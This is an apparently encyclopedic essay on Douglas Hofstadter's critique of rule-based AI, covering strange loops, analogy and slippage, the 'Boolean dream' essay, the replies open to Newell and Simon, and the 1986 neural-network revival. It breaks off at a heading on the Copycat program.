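# Douglas Hofstadter's critique of artificial intelligence and the reception of his work on analogy

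## Hofstadter, symbolic AI and the terms of the dispute

Douglas Hofstadter (born 1945) is an American cognitive scientist, best known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Since the late 1970s he has argued that human thinking consists largely of making analogies, in which a person sees something new as another case of something familiar. In his view, the artificial intelligence research of the time left this ability out, because its programs applied rules to descriptions that programmers had already written. He and his students at Indiana University built small programs to show what they thought was missing, but few AI researchers followed them. The systems that eventually learned to converse and translate were instead neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and their success has led Hofstadter to give up some of his beliefs about machines. The implications for his theory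 of thinking are less clear.

Hofstadter came to the subject from physics, with a 1975 doctorate from the University of Oregon on the energy levels of electrons in a crystal under a magnetic field. *The Atlantic*'s 2013 profile of him, *The man who would teach machines to think*, traces *Gödel, Escher, Bach* to a letter he started writing to a friend about Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof, which showed that a mathematical system can make statements about itself. After thirty handwritten pages he decided not to send it. Seven years later he had a 777-page book, which won the 1980 Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction. In chapter two of *Mind-Body Problems*, the science writer John Horgan calls the book an assault on the mind-body problem, the question of how a physical brain can have a mind. Hofstadter's answer is based on what he calls a strange loop, a system of levels that turns back on itself.

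Hofstadter joined Indiana University's computer science department in 1977, was at the University of Michigan from 1984 to 1988, and then returned to Indiana to direct the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, a small group made up of him and his graduate students. *Synopsis of the Workshop on Humor and Cognition* (Hofstadter and Gabora, 1989) lists among the students David Chalmers, who became a leading philosopher of consciousness; Robert French, who later built a program that makes analogies between objects on a table; and Melanie Mitchell, who worked with Hofstadter to develop Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of letters.

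### Symbolic AI, neural networks and language models

When Hofstadter entered the field, most of its researchers practised symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores its knowledge as explicit statements and reasons by applying rules to them. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that these statements usually take the form of logic, with ordinary words standing for the concepts. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, set out the theory behind the approach in their physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that thinking is the manipulation of structures built from basic symbols, and that a machine that can do this has everything it needs for intelligence.

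A toy example shows the method at work. In 1972 burglars working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate complex in Washington. The White House hid its connection with them, and the scandal forced Nixon to resign in 1974. A programmer might enter two facts and a rule:

```
crime(break_in)
conceals(nixon, break_in)

IF crime(y) AND conceals(x, y) THEN obstructs_justice(x)
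```

The program looks for values of x and y that satisfy both conditions. It finds `nixon` and `break_in` and adds a new statement, `obstructs_justice(nixon)`. Anyone can check the steps, and the conclusion is certain if the facts and the rule are right. But the program would run the same way if the programmer replaced every name with a meaningless code, because the rule only requires the same tokens to appear in the right places. If the programmer had typed `hides` in the second fact and left `conceals` in the rule, the program would have concluded nothing. A person also had to decide, without any help from the program, that these two facts were worth recording out of the thousands available about Watergate.

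Nobody writes such statements into a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and passes on a result. To train the network, researchers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust every connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the connections hold what the network has learned, though no single connection corresponds to a fact about Nixon. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls meeting Geoffrey Hinton when this was still an outsider's approach. Most people in AI then assumed, as Wright did, that a human would have to deliberately build the link between words and their meanings into a machine.

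A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given a stretch of words, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models all start out this way. They are never given a dictionary, yet, as Wright notes, they come to represent meanings with a subtlety that researchers took some time to understand. A model trained on enough American newspapers will supply "Watergate" where a sentence about a later scandal calls for it. In 1979, nobody had to ask whether a model that does this is doing anything like what a person does when they see the resemblance between the two scandals.

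### What happens when someone says "another Watergate"

In November 1986 Americans learned that officials in Ronald Reagan's administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, at a time when Congress had restricted aid to them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser during the affair, compared it with Nixon's Watergate scandal in *Iran-Contra Ethical Conduct and Public Policy* (2003). He wrote that both scandals threatened an administration's survival, and that Watergate had already shown what deceit and destroyed evidence could do to a president. In a passage reproduced in the course notes *CCM*, Hofstadter and two members of his group, Chalmers and French, give "coming to understand the Iran-Contra affair in terms of Watergate" as an example of how a mind finds order in chaos.

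To compare the scandals, a person needs a *representation* of each one, meaning a structured description that the mind (or a program) can work with. The two facts in the toy example are a representation of Watergate with very little detail. A campaign manager would describe the same events as a lesson about dirty tricks, and a newspaper editor might describe them as a triumph of reporting. Because the description depends on the context and on who is looking, Chalmers and his co-authors think it a mistake to suppose that perception attaches one fixed representation to each situation.

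An *analogy* maps a source situation (Mitchell calls it the "base"), here Watergate, onto a target, here Iran-Contra. Nixon corresponds to Reagan, the burglary to the arms deals, and the White House's lies about the burglary to the officials' lies about the arms deals. The mapping also generates expectations. Someone who remembered Watergate knew to ask in 1986 what the president had known and whether his aides would protect him. Such expectations can be wrong. Someone might have expected Reagan to resign as Nixon did, but he served out his term.

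The corresponding items are not the same, so the analogy depends on *slippage*, which means letting one concept stand in for a related one under the pressure of the context. Hofstadter and Gabora describe analogy-making as recognizing that two situations which look quite different are really the same, as long as certain slippages are made. The situations then share a "conceptual skeleton". For the two scandals, it might be that a president's men do something illegal and hide it, and the hiding puts the president in danger. For both scandals to fit this description, "burglary" has to slip to "arms sale" and "election campaign" to "foreign policy". Few people would call these concepts closely related in general, but they become so when someone is thinking about presidents and cover-ups.

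Hofstadter and Gabora distinguish slippages from slips, or errors. They add that a slippage can involve more or less "tension", which leaves room for reasonable people to disagree about an analogy. The journalist Mark Danner (1997), in *Iran-Contra in the Light of History*, disagreed with this one. He told a fellow panellist that little was to be learned from grouping Iran-Contra with Watergate. He said that the actions were quite different, that Watergate concerned domestic politics, and that what really set Iran-Contra apart was how long it had dragged on. In Hofstadter's terms, Danner judged that the slippage from domestic politics to foreign policy stretched the comparison too far to be useful, which is different from accusing the other side of faulty logic.

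A mind can also fail to make a slippage that the situation requires. Hofstadter and Gabora illustrate this with a Cold War joke. An American boasts that anyone in his country can stand in front of the White House and shout "Down with Reagan!" A Russian replies that his people are just as free, because they can stand in front of the Kremlin and shout "Down with Reagan!" The Russian has let the White House slip to the Kremlin but has left Reagan unchanged.

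All of this presupposes that Watergate came to mind. Hofstadter calls the process that brings it to mind *high-level perception*, which Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) define as making sense of complex data at an abstract, conceptual level. The word "perception" can mislead, because the senses have little to do with it. In *Presidential Lectures*, Hofstadter imagines reading a newspaper report about one group violently driving out another and thinking of the phrase "ethnic cleansing", which appears nowhere in the report. The same phrase would have come to him if he had heard the report read aloud or read it in Braille, but it would be absurd to say that he had perceived ethnic cleansing with his ears or his fingertips. The same goes for a reader of the first stories about arms for Iran who thought of Watergate. In its *FARG Research Overview*, the Center for Research on Concepts and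 Cognition places such cases on a continuum that runs from recognizing the color red, through recognizing a mess in the back seat of a car, to recognizing a mess in a friend's romantic life. Hofstadter sees no sharp line on this continuum between perceiving and thinking.

He also argues that recognizing even ordinary things takes some slippage, because no new instance of a category exactly matches an earlier one. Over time, these inexact matches widen the category. "Watergate" was the name of a building, then of a scandal, and eventually its last syllable became a label for scandals in general. The Conversation's *How -gate became the syllable of scandal* (2022) follows the label as far as "Ponytailgate", a 2015 episode in which New Zealand's prime minister kept tugging a waitress's hair, and raises the question of whether that belongs in the same category as corruption and conspiracy. Slippage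 explains how a category grows but does not by itself determine where it should end.

### What Hofstadter held about thinking machines

Hofstadter objected to the method of symbolic AI. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter charge that much traditional work ignored high-level perception by starting from representations that programmers had coded by hand. When a programmer types `crime(break_in)`, someone has already classified the event as a crime, and Hofstadter thought that classification was the interesting part. The three also reject, even in principle, the defence that another module will one day supply the descriptions and that researchers can study reasoning separately until then. They argue that what a description should contain depends on how a mind is about to use it, so building the description and using it have to go on together. Other researchers on analogy disagreed and thought it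 sensible to study the mapping step by itself.

Hofstadter's group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, proposed an alternative with no central reasoner. It describes thinking as a "churning, swarming activity" of thousands or millions of tiny processes that have no information about one another and often work at cross-purposes, with coherent thoughts emerging from their combined activity. The group declines to call its work AI research, saying that it builds models to understand human minds and has no interest in making computers smarter. Its members say they are delighted when a program makes a clumsy, stupid error.

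Hofstadter made these criticisms while accepting that machine intelligence was possible. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in a passage that Mind Matters (2019) quotes, he has no doubt that "a totally reductionist but incomprehensible explanation of the brain exists" in principle. The difficulty was putting that explanation into terms people could grasp, which he thought required "soft" concepts such as levels and meanings. His position on machines was the same nearly forty years later. The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) quotes an article he wrote that year, which was highly critical of machine translation but saw "no fundamental reason that machines could not, in principle, someday think".

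Hofstadter (1981) argues for this in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue between three students. Two of them object that a simulation is never the real thing, just as a hurricane simulated on a computer gets nobody wet. The third, Sandy, replies that thinking differs from hurricanes because it already goes on in several billion brains, no two of them physically alike, and nobody supposes that only one of them really thinks. "What's important, then," Sandy says, "is the abstract pattern, not the medium." Sandy asks how anyone could deny that thinking was taking place if the same pattern of activity arose in a new medium. One of the others points out that somebody still has to establish that the pattern is the same. Sandy answers that conversation will reveal it, which is the idea behind the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes that test if an interrogator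 exchanging typed messages cannot tell it from a person.

Hofstadter thus opposed the best-known philosophical critics of AI, although he shared some of their complaints. Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that human skill rests on bodily know-how and a sense of context that nobody can spell out as facts and rules. Hofstadter made a similar case against symbolic AI, but concluded that researchers should write a different kind of program, in which rules govern only the smallest, lowest-level processes.

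Hofstadter's disagreement with the philosopher John Searle went deeper. Searle imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In The New York Review of Books, he reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology Hofstadter edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and described its main aim as advancing the theory that "minds just are computer programs of certain kinds". In a later letter to the same publication, Searle claimed that specific biological processes in brains cause consciousness, and that any other system would need the relevant causal powers to do the same. He denied holding that silicon cannot think, a view sometimes attributed to him. His position allowed for the possibility of a thinking machine, but it rejected Hofstadter's view that the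 abstract pattern could be sufficient for thinking.

The physicist Roger Penrose started from Gödel, as Hofstadter did, but reached the opposite conclusion. Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that if such a system captured all of a mathematician's reasoning, the mathematician could still see that the unprovable statement was true, and so could do something the system could not. Hofstadter's former student Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), gives the intended conclusion as "human thought is uncomputable". A common reply is that the mathematician can see the truth of the statement only by knowing that the system is consistent, and people may have no way of knowing this about a system as complicated as their own minds. Penrose (1990), in *Emperor's new mind*, holds that mental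 states depend on the same physical laws as inanimate objects, and asks whether a computer could follow those laws; Hofstadter assumed that it could.

Hofstadter thought that machines could think in principle, and he also had expectations about when they would do so and what they would be like inside. He thought human-level AI was very far off. In the 1970s he saw it as a great intellectual adventure whose end was, in the mathematician Jack Schwartz's phrase, a hundred Nobel Prizes away, and for a long time he gave it no chance of arriving in his lifetime or his children's. He also thought that real artificial intelligence would need complexity comparable to the brain's and the same general kind of mental architecture, realized in new hardware. He did not expect it from anything far simpler in design.

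These expectations support each other, since a machine as intricate as a brain would presumably take a very long time to work out. But either could be wrong without the other. Hofstadter would be wrong only about timing if a machine as intricate as a brain matched human beings within a few decades, and only about complexity if a simple design succeeded after two hundred years. By 2023, language models had shaken his confidence in both expectations.

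## Gödel, Escher, Bach and the attack on rule-based AI, 1979–1985

Hofstadter had expected a thinking machine to be very intricate since *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which asks how a flexible mind can run on inflexible parts. A computer does exactly what its instructions require, whereas people cope with ambiguity, notice when a rule has stopped making sense, and see resemblances that nobody has pointed out to them. AI research looked paradoxical to him, since it meant writing rules that "tell inflexible machines how to be flexible". He thought it could succeed if the rigid rules and the flexible behaviour belonged to different levels of the system.

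### Rigid rules and flexible thought

In the first chapter Hofstadter sets a puzzle with strings of the letters M, I and U. The player starts with MI, may apply four rules in any order, and has to produce MU.

```
If a string ends in I, add a U at the end      MI    → MIU
If a string starts with M, double the rest     MIU   → MIUIU
Replace any III with U                         MIIII → MUI
Delete any UU                                  MUUI  → MI
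```

Most players generate strings for a while (MI, MII, MIIII, MUI) and then begin to suspect that MU is out of reach. They are right, because MU has no I's and the rules can never reduce the number of I's to zero. The starting string has one I. The second rule doubles the number of I's, the third removes three, and the other two leave the number unchanged. Neither doubling nor subtracting three can turn a number that is not a multiple of three into one that is, and zero is a multiple of three.

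A program that only applied the four rules could run forever without detecting this. Hofstadter considers it a basic property of intelligence that "it can jump out of the task which it is performing" and look for patterns in what it has done. He leaves open the possibility that programs could do this too, since one set of rules could examine the strings that another set produces, and he expects an intelligent program to need rules on many such levels.

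A regularity in a system's behaviour may also have no rule behind it. Hofstadter recalls talking to two programmers whose shared computer slowed down sharply once about 35 people were using it. He joked that they should find where the number 35 was stored and change it to 60. No such number was stored. The limit resulted from how the whole system divided its time and memory among users, and he calls such a feature an epiphenomenon. The same could be true of reasoning. People who hear that Nixon concealed a crime conclude that he obstructed justice, but their heads may not contain a rule for this that a programmer could copy.

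Hofstadter uses the difference between levels to rebut the argument that a machine built on logic can only be logical. Someone may believe that 2 + 2 = 5 while every neuron in their brain works perfectly. The neurons follow the laws of physics, and the mistake exists only at the level of beliefs. By the same reasoning, a computer could add and compare numbers faultlessly while the program running on it was confused, or had a good idea. This answers one objection to thinking machines but does not suggest how to build one. Most systems with rigid parts are not flexible at any level, so Hofstadter also needed to explain what kind of organization makes some of them flexible.

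### The ant colony and active symbols

His best-known picture of that organization comes in the dialogue "Ant Fugue", in which an anteater describes his friendship with Aunt Hillary, an ant colony. He talks to her by drawing lines in damp earth with a stick. The ants follow the lines and form new trails, and he can tell from the finished trails what she is thinking, though none of the ants knows about the conversation.

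A single ant wanders more or less at random. If enough ants gather in one place, they attract others and form a team, while a smaller group soon breaks up. Small teams make up larger ones, which carry particular types of ant to where the colony needs them. At the highest level, large patterns of teams can trigger one another and function as concepts. The colony's knowledge lies in how the different types of ant are spread through it. When the anteater arrives, the ants run around in panic, which changes their distribution, and the new distribution amounts to the colony's knowledge that he has come. Although the ants are terrified, the colony, Aunt Hillary, is pleased to see a friend.

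The same ants had once made up a different colony, the mathematically gifted Johant Sebastiant Fermant. A thunderstorm scattered them, and although they all survived, they came together again as Aunt Hillary, so Fermant no longer existed. The pattern is what matters, as in Hofstadter's later coffeehouse dialogue.

In a brain, neurons take the place of ants. Each responds only to the signals that reach it and has no information about what the brain is thinking. Hofstadter proposed that certain large patterns of firing correspond to concepts, and called them *active symbols*. In the toy program about Watergate, the token `nixon` sits in memory until a rule uses it. An active symbol for Nixon would be a pattern of activity that other patterns can trigger. It would tend to trigger others, such as those for Watergate or resignation, depending on what else is active at the time.

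When Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, experiments gave conflicting evidence about where in the brain the neural patterns he called symbols might be. The psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run a maze and then removed parts of their cortex. The rats got worse at the maze in proportion to how much tissue he removed, and it made little difference where he removed it from. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, however, touched single points on patients' exposed brains with an electrode and evoked what they described as specific memories. Hofstadter considered several ways to reconcile these results, including the possibility that the brain stores a memory locally but in many places. He also allowed that two symbols might share most of their neurons and differ only in how those neurons fire. His theory therefore left open what an active symbol looks like physically, which made it hard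 to test against the brain.

The dialogue describes an alternative to symbolic AI in enough detail for someone to try building it, but its ant colony isn't evidence for the theory either. Nobody has had a conversation with an ant colony, and a reader who agrees with Searle about the Chinese room will deny that Aunt Hillary understands anything.

### A program for Bongard problems

In the chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that ends with ten predictions about the future of AI, Hofstadter sketches a program for solving Bongard problems. These are visual puzzles by the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, who published a hundred of them in a 1967 book on pattern recognition. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find what all the pictures on one side have in common that distinguishes them from those on the other.

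In one puzzle of circles and triangles that Hofstadter discusses, one of the left-hand pictures shows a circle with a triangle inside it and another outside. He lists many correct ways to describe this picture. It contains three shapes, or two triangles and a circle, or one curved shape and two straight-edged ones, or a circle with the same kind of shape inside and outside. The other eleven pictures determine which description is useful.

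In Hofstadter's sketch, the program first looks for simple features such as line segments, curves, sizes and positions, and uses them to write a provisional description of each picture. It then compares the descriptions. Counting the shapes does not separate the two sides. "Contains a circle and a triangle" is no better, because it is true of all twelve pictures, and so is "has one shape inside another". But once the program has noticed that "inside" keeps turning up, it can rewrite its descriptions around that relation and record which shape is where:

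```
left:    inner = triangle    outer = circle
right:   inner = circle      outer = triangle
```

To reach that solution, the program had to discard the second triangle in the first picture, even though it had been reasonable to record it at first.

Several parts of the sketched program do this together. A component that Hofstadter nicknames Sam looks for sameness within and between descriptions. A network of concepts links related terms, so the program can replace a description that isn't working with a nearby one. The program can also describe its own descriptions. In another of Bongard's puzzles, each picture on the left contains three identical elements and each on the right contains four. The elements vary from picture to picture, so the descriptions have little in common until the program finds that the number three appears in all of those on the left.

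Hofstadter thought that skill at these puzzles "lies very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence". They illustrate what he found missing from the Watergate program, which received its facts in final form and could not reconsider them. But a programmer would still have to supply some of his own program's knowledge by hand, including basic vocabulary such as "inside" and "triangle" and the links between concepts. Hofstadter only sketched this program, but his student Harry Foundalis completed one along the same lines, Phaeaco, in 2006. Researchers now also try Bongard's puzzles on language models that accept images.

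### From Gödel's sentence to the self

Hofstadter meant all this to support his larger thesis that a self is based on a strange loop, in which moving up or down through a system's levels leads back to the starting point. One of Bach's canons, for example, rises a whole tone with each repetition and after six returns to its original key, an octave higher. In a lithograph by M. C. Escher, two hands draw each other.

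The most important example for Hofstadter is the sentence that Gödel constructed in 1931. Gödel gave every formula and every proof in a formal system of arithmetic its own code number. A claim about proofs then becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. Now take the following formula, in which *y* stands for any number:

*U(y)*: no number encodes a proof of the formula obtained by putting *y* into formula number *y*.

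*U* is itself a formula, so it has a code number, *u*. Putting *u* into *U* gives *U(u)*, which states that there is no proof of the formula obtained by putting *u* into formula number *u*. Formula number *u* is *U*, so putting *u* into it gives *U(u)* again. The sentence therefore states that it has no proof. If the system proved it, it would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove this sentence, which means the sentence is true.

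Gödel had in mind the system of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to give mathematics a secure logical foundation. According to notes on Hofstadter's book from Loyola Marymount University, they had gone to great trouble to keep self-reference out. They failed because any system that can express enough arithmetic can also encode statements about itself.

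Hofstadter saw a parallel between Gödel's theorem and the brain. Someone who reads Gödel's sentence only as a claim about numbers could search for a proof forever without learning why there isn't one. To see why, they have to read the sentence at a higher level, as a statement about proofs. Hofstadter wrote that Gödel's result suggests, "though by no means does it prove", that some facts about the brain may likewise make sense only in terms of high-level concepts such as belief and self. He acknowledged that this is an analogy.

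Hofstadter explains the self in terms of active symbols. An animal with symbols for everything important in its surroundings would be missing something obvious if it had no symbol for itself. Hofstadter thinks this self-symbol keeps track of which other symbols are active and influences what they do, while they also change it. He describes this as a loop in which "the top level reaches back down towards the bottom level and influences it", even though the bottom level determines everything at the top.

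This can sound as if thoughts push neurons by some extra force. Hofstadter addressed that worry in a later dialogue, "Who Shoves Whom Around Inside the Careenium?", about a table on which many tiny magnetic marbles roll and collide. Some stick together in large, slow clusters that respond to knocks from outside. A viewer who follows the marbles can explain every movement without mentioning the clusters. In a speeded-up film, the marbles blur and the viewer sees clusters influencing one another. Both explanations are correct, and the second adds no new forces. When Hofstadter writes that a self influences its neurons, he is giving the second kind of explanation.

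Hofstadter felt that many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had missed its central point, and he restated it in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). Scientific American's review of that book, *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, begins with the reviewer pointing a webcam at the screen of the computer it was plugged into, which produced a long corridor of screens within screens. This set-up is a loop, but Hofstadter does not think it has even a rudimentary self, because the camera passes on patches of light without recognizing anything. In a passage from the book quoted by the literary magazine Numéro Cinq (2010), he says a self depends on "a truly rich, fluidly extensible set of symbols". Given those, he thinks an "I" will arise as inevitably as Gödel's loops did in *Principia Mathematica*.

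Hofstadter concluded that if a self is a pattern, other people's brains can hold a coarse copy of it after the person dies. Horgan relates that Hofstadter applied this idea to his late wife, writing that her "interiority" remained in the world, and that he called what survives of a person in others a "soular corona", after the halo visible around the sun during an eclipse.

The main philosophical difficulty is that a strange loop explains how a system can represent itself, but it isn't obvious that it also explains why the system should have any experience. Chalmers pressed the general form of this objection in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), where he called it the hard problem. In his view, even a complete account of self-monitoring leaves open why any feeling accompanies it. Hofstadter replies that the loop is all there is to having a self, and that the loop produces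 the appearance of something further. Readers who think Chalmers's question is a real one are unlikely to accept that answer, and no experiment so far has decided between the two views.

### Does intelligence need a strange loop?

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* presents a theory of selves, which could be true even if machines could be highly intelligent without having a self. The book also makes a claim about intelligence. Hofstadter writes in the introduction that strange loops involving "rules that change themselves, directly or indirectly, are at the core of intelligence". He had in mind people's ability to revise how they approach a problem, as when a player of the MU puzzle gives up making strings and starts counting.

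Like many readers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson learned from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as a young man that self-reference would be central to building AI. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), he argues that language models have refuted this. By September 2026, AI systems outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks with clear enough standards for judging them, and their developers had not needed to put anything about self-reference into the network, the training process or the hardware. The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can. According to Aaronson, this ability is a by-product of learning to predict text, as is their ability to discuss Pokémon or plate tectonics.

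Aaronson sets aside two apparent exceptions. Developers often give a model instructions about its identity and role, but it can behave intelligently without them. A model also uses the words it has already produced to generate each new one. Aaronson regards this as ordinary feedback, and Hofstadter would have trouble disagreeing, given his own writing about the camera and the screen.

Aaronson argues that the famous uses of self-reference in mathematics were negative, showing that no complete and sound proof system for arithmetic exists and that no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop. To build a computer, engineers only had to make its instruction set general enough, and it could then run programs on their own code without further work. He thinks a different tradition has turned out to be right about intelligence, one that connects it with prediction, and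 prediction with compression, or finding ever shorter descriptions of data.

Aaronson also considers the reply that a strange loop might emerge in a language model without anyone designing it. He accepts that Hofstadter never required engineers to build one in. Hofstadter's favourite example is a loop that its designers had tried to prevent, so the absence of self-reference in a language model's design is weak evidence that the trained model has none. Aaronson responds by asking whether anyone who had not grown up with *Gödel, Escher, Bach* would find this a useful way to think about language models.

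That is a fair challenge, because showing that a loop exists is not enough. *Principia Mathematica* contains Gödel's sentence, but nobody uses it to add two numbers. A language model could similarly contain a representation of itself that plays no part in translating or writing code. To defend the claim about intelligence, someone would have to find such a representation and show that disabling it makes the model worse at general reasoning. Alexis Hunt, one of Aaronson's readers, suggested in a comment that the relevant kind of self-reference is the ability to reason about one's own thinking. Hunt noted that models already help to supervise the training of other models, and that it is hard to tell whether a model is introspecting or making up a plausible story, though the same doubt applies to people.

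So the idea has failed as a claim about what engineers have to build. The weaker version, in which the loop emerges and matters, has not been refuted, mainly because nobody has tested it in the way just described. This failure does not affect the thesis about selves. Aaronson himself calls consciousness extremely mysterious and allows that Hofstadter may be right to connect it with self-reference.

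### Waking up from the Boolean dream

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* criticized symbolic AI only in passing. Hofstadter made the attack explicit in an essay that Indiana University issued as a technical report in November 1982 (Hofstadter, 1982). Its title, *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*, plays on *Artificial Intelligence: Cognition as Computation*, a paper by the Stanford researcher Avron Barr. The essay is better known as "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream, or, Subcognition as Computation", its title in the 1985 collection *Metamagical Themas*. According to Cut the Knot's contents list for the collection, it ends the part called "Spirit and Substrate", directly after the dialogue about the marbles.

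The "Boolean dream" is named after George Boole, whose *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854) set out an algebra of logic. Boole's laws apply to whole propositions. Hofstadter thought that AI had inherited from Boole the assumption that the laws of thinking are rules for combining thoughts, and he argued against it. He thought Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis was its modern form.

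Hofstadter begins by claiming that the hardest part of thinking is over very quickly. He reports Simon as saying that everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level, roughly the time it takes to recognize one's mother. Hofstadter held the opposite, that everything of interest happens *below* 100 milliseconds. In that time, something converts about a hundred million dots of light on the retina into the single idea "mother". Simon could start a theory from that recognition, but Hofstadter considered how it happens to be the major question for AI.

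Hofstadter calls the processes below this threshold *subcognition* and argues that they are not small thoughts. A neuron's firing no more stands for "mother" than a single ant stands for one of Aunt Hillary's opinions. People are not aware of these processes and cannot report them, so asking experts how they reason and writing down the answers, a common way of building AI programs in the early 1980s, will not reveal them.

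He then argues that symbols must be active to have real meaning. In his view, a token such as `nixon` means something only to the programmer, while the symbols in a brain get their meaning from how they respond to the world and to one another. He writes that there is "no central manipulator, no central program" directing the brain's symbols.

Finally, he compares the regularities of thought to the laws of gases. Halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure. This law holds because an enormous number of collisions average out, even though no molecule follows a rule about pressure. Similarly, he thinks people often reason roughly logically because of the combined effect of huge numbers of subcognitive events. A programmer who writes the logic in directly copies the outcome without the process that produces it.

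Hofstadter concluded that a program should model subcognition and let thoughts emerge from it. In a 1983 New York Times profile, he said AI had to be "stood on its head" and become entirely bottom-up.

### What Newell and Simon could answer

Newell and Simon had good evidence on their side, much of it from puzzles like this one:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
  ------
  ROBERT
```

Each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried. The next column adds two L's and the carried 1, so R is odd. In the second column from the left, O + E ends in O, so E is either 0 or, with a carried 1, 9. T is already 0, so E is 9. The leftmost column gives R = 5 + G + 1, so R is greater than 6. Since R is odd and 9 is taken, R is 7. The remaining digits follow in the same way, and the sum is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

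People can spend minutes solving a problem, and they can talk while they do it. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud and wrote programs that followed the recorded reasoning quite closely, using rules about what to do in each situation. Their theory seems to describe this kind of thinking well, and all of it takes place well above 100 milliseconds. These results make it hard to maintain Hofstadter's claim that everything of interest happens below that level.

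They could also defend leaving out the lower levels. Simon had argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to consist of parts whose inner workings have little effect on how the parts interact. A chemist can predict a reaction without calculating what happens inside an atomic nucleus. The gas laws support Simon's argument too, because engineers use them to design engines without referring to molecules. If thought has regularities as dependable as those of gases, a theory can state them directly.

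Newell and Simon also took recognition into account and did not think of symbols as inert. Simon and Edward Feigenbaum had developed EPAM, a program that learned to recognize items by sorting them through a series of tests. Under Newell and Simon's definition, a symbol refers to something if it enables the system to affect that thing or to behave in ways that depend on it. This definition is broad enough to cover any general-purpose computer, including one simulating an ant colony. Hofstadter believed that a computer could think, so he did not object to the hypothesis in that broad form. He disagreed with the further assumption that a program's symbols should correspond to the concepts a person would use to describe their own thinking.

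Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the task. Even in the sum, solvers have to notice that the column with two O's is worth looking at, and they do this quickly and without explanation. A programmer can replace this step with a rule because the puzzle contains only letters, digits and columns, and everyone agrees on how to describe them. Nobody had a similar list of elements for Watergate, or for all the shapes that people recognize as the letter A. Simon's argument from chemistry works when the lower level always produces the same few kinds of item. If the items have to be worked out afresh each time, as in the Bongard problem where the second triangle turned out not to matter, a theory that leaves out the lower level omits a large part of the subject.

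### The neural-network revival of 1986

A year after *Metamagical Themas* appeared, David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published a bottom-up alternative to symbolic AI that proved far more influential than Hofstadter's. Their two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) made neural networks respectable again. Supporters of the approach, known as connectionism, also argued from the speed of the brain. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had pointed out in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) that neurons need a few milliseconds to respond, so a brain that recognizes something in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Conventional programs needed far more, so the brain must be doing a great many things at once.

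The connectionists shared Hofstadter's view of rules. Rumelhart and McClelland trained one of the best-known connectionist networks to produce the past tense of English verbs, first on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 410 more. Partway through, it began to make errors like those of small children, adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right. The network contained no rule for regular verbs, although its errors made it look as if it had just discovered one. It had only connection strengths, which the many regular examples had shifted. This is very close to Hofstadter's picture of a law of thought as the statistical outcome of smaller events, although critics soon objected that the network also made errors no child would make.

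The two approaches differed over where concepts come from. Hinton demonstrated the connectionist answer in 1986 with a network that learned about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each and identical family trees. The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has father...". Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and in one run it got the remaining four right. Some of its internal units had come to indicate a person's generation, and others the person's branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these concepts. They formed because they were useful for both families, so the network had in effect used the analogy between them.

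Hofstadter, by contrast, wrote the concepts into his programs. He gave them names and links to related concepts, and left only their activation to chance and context. An abstract in the collection *Douglas Hofstadter* explains why. It describes Letter Spirit, a later project by his group on designing alphabets in a consistent style. The group believed that creativity follows automatically from concepts that are flexible and sensitive enough to context, so they set out to model such concepts directly. They still expected high-level behaviour to emerge "as a statistical consequence" of many small computations. Hofstadter and Mitchell came to place this kind of model between symbolic AI and connectionism.

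The compromise had practical advantages in the 1980s. To study slippage, a researcher has to be able to see that "first" has given way to "last", and why. That is easy when both concepts are labelled parts of a program and very difficult when each is a pattern spread over many unlabelled units. The networks of the time were also small, and Hinton's family network could answer only the one form of question he had trained it on. But explicit concepts required more work as the subject grew, because a person had to choose each one and decide what it was related to. Hofstadter limited this work by using very small worlds. By January 1984, when MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory issued his memo *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984), he had chosen one that consisted of little more than the alphabet.

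## Copycat, a program that makes analogies, 1983–1995

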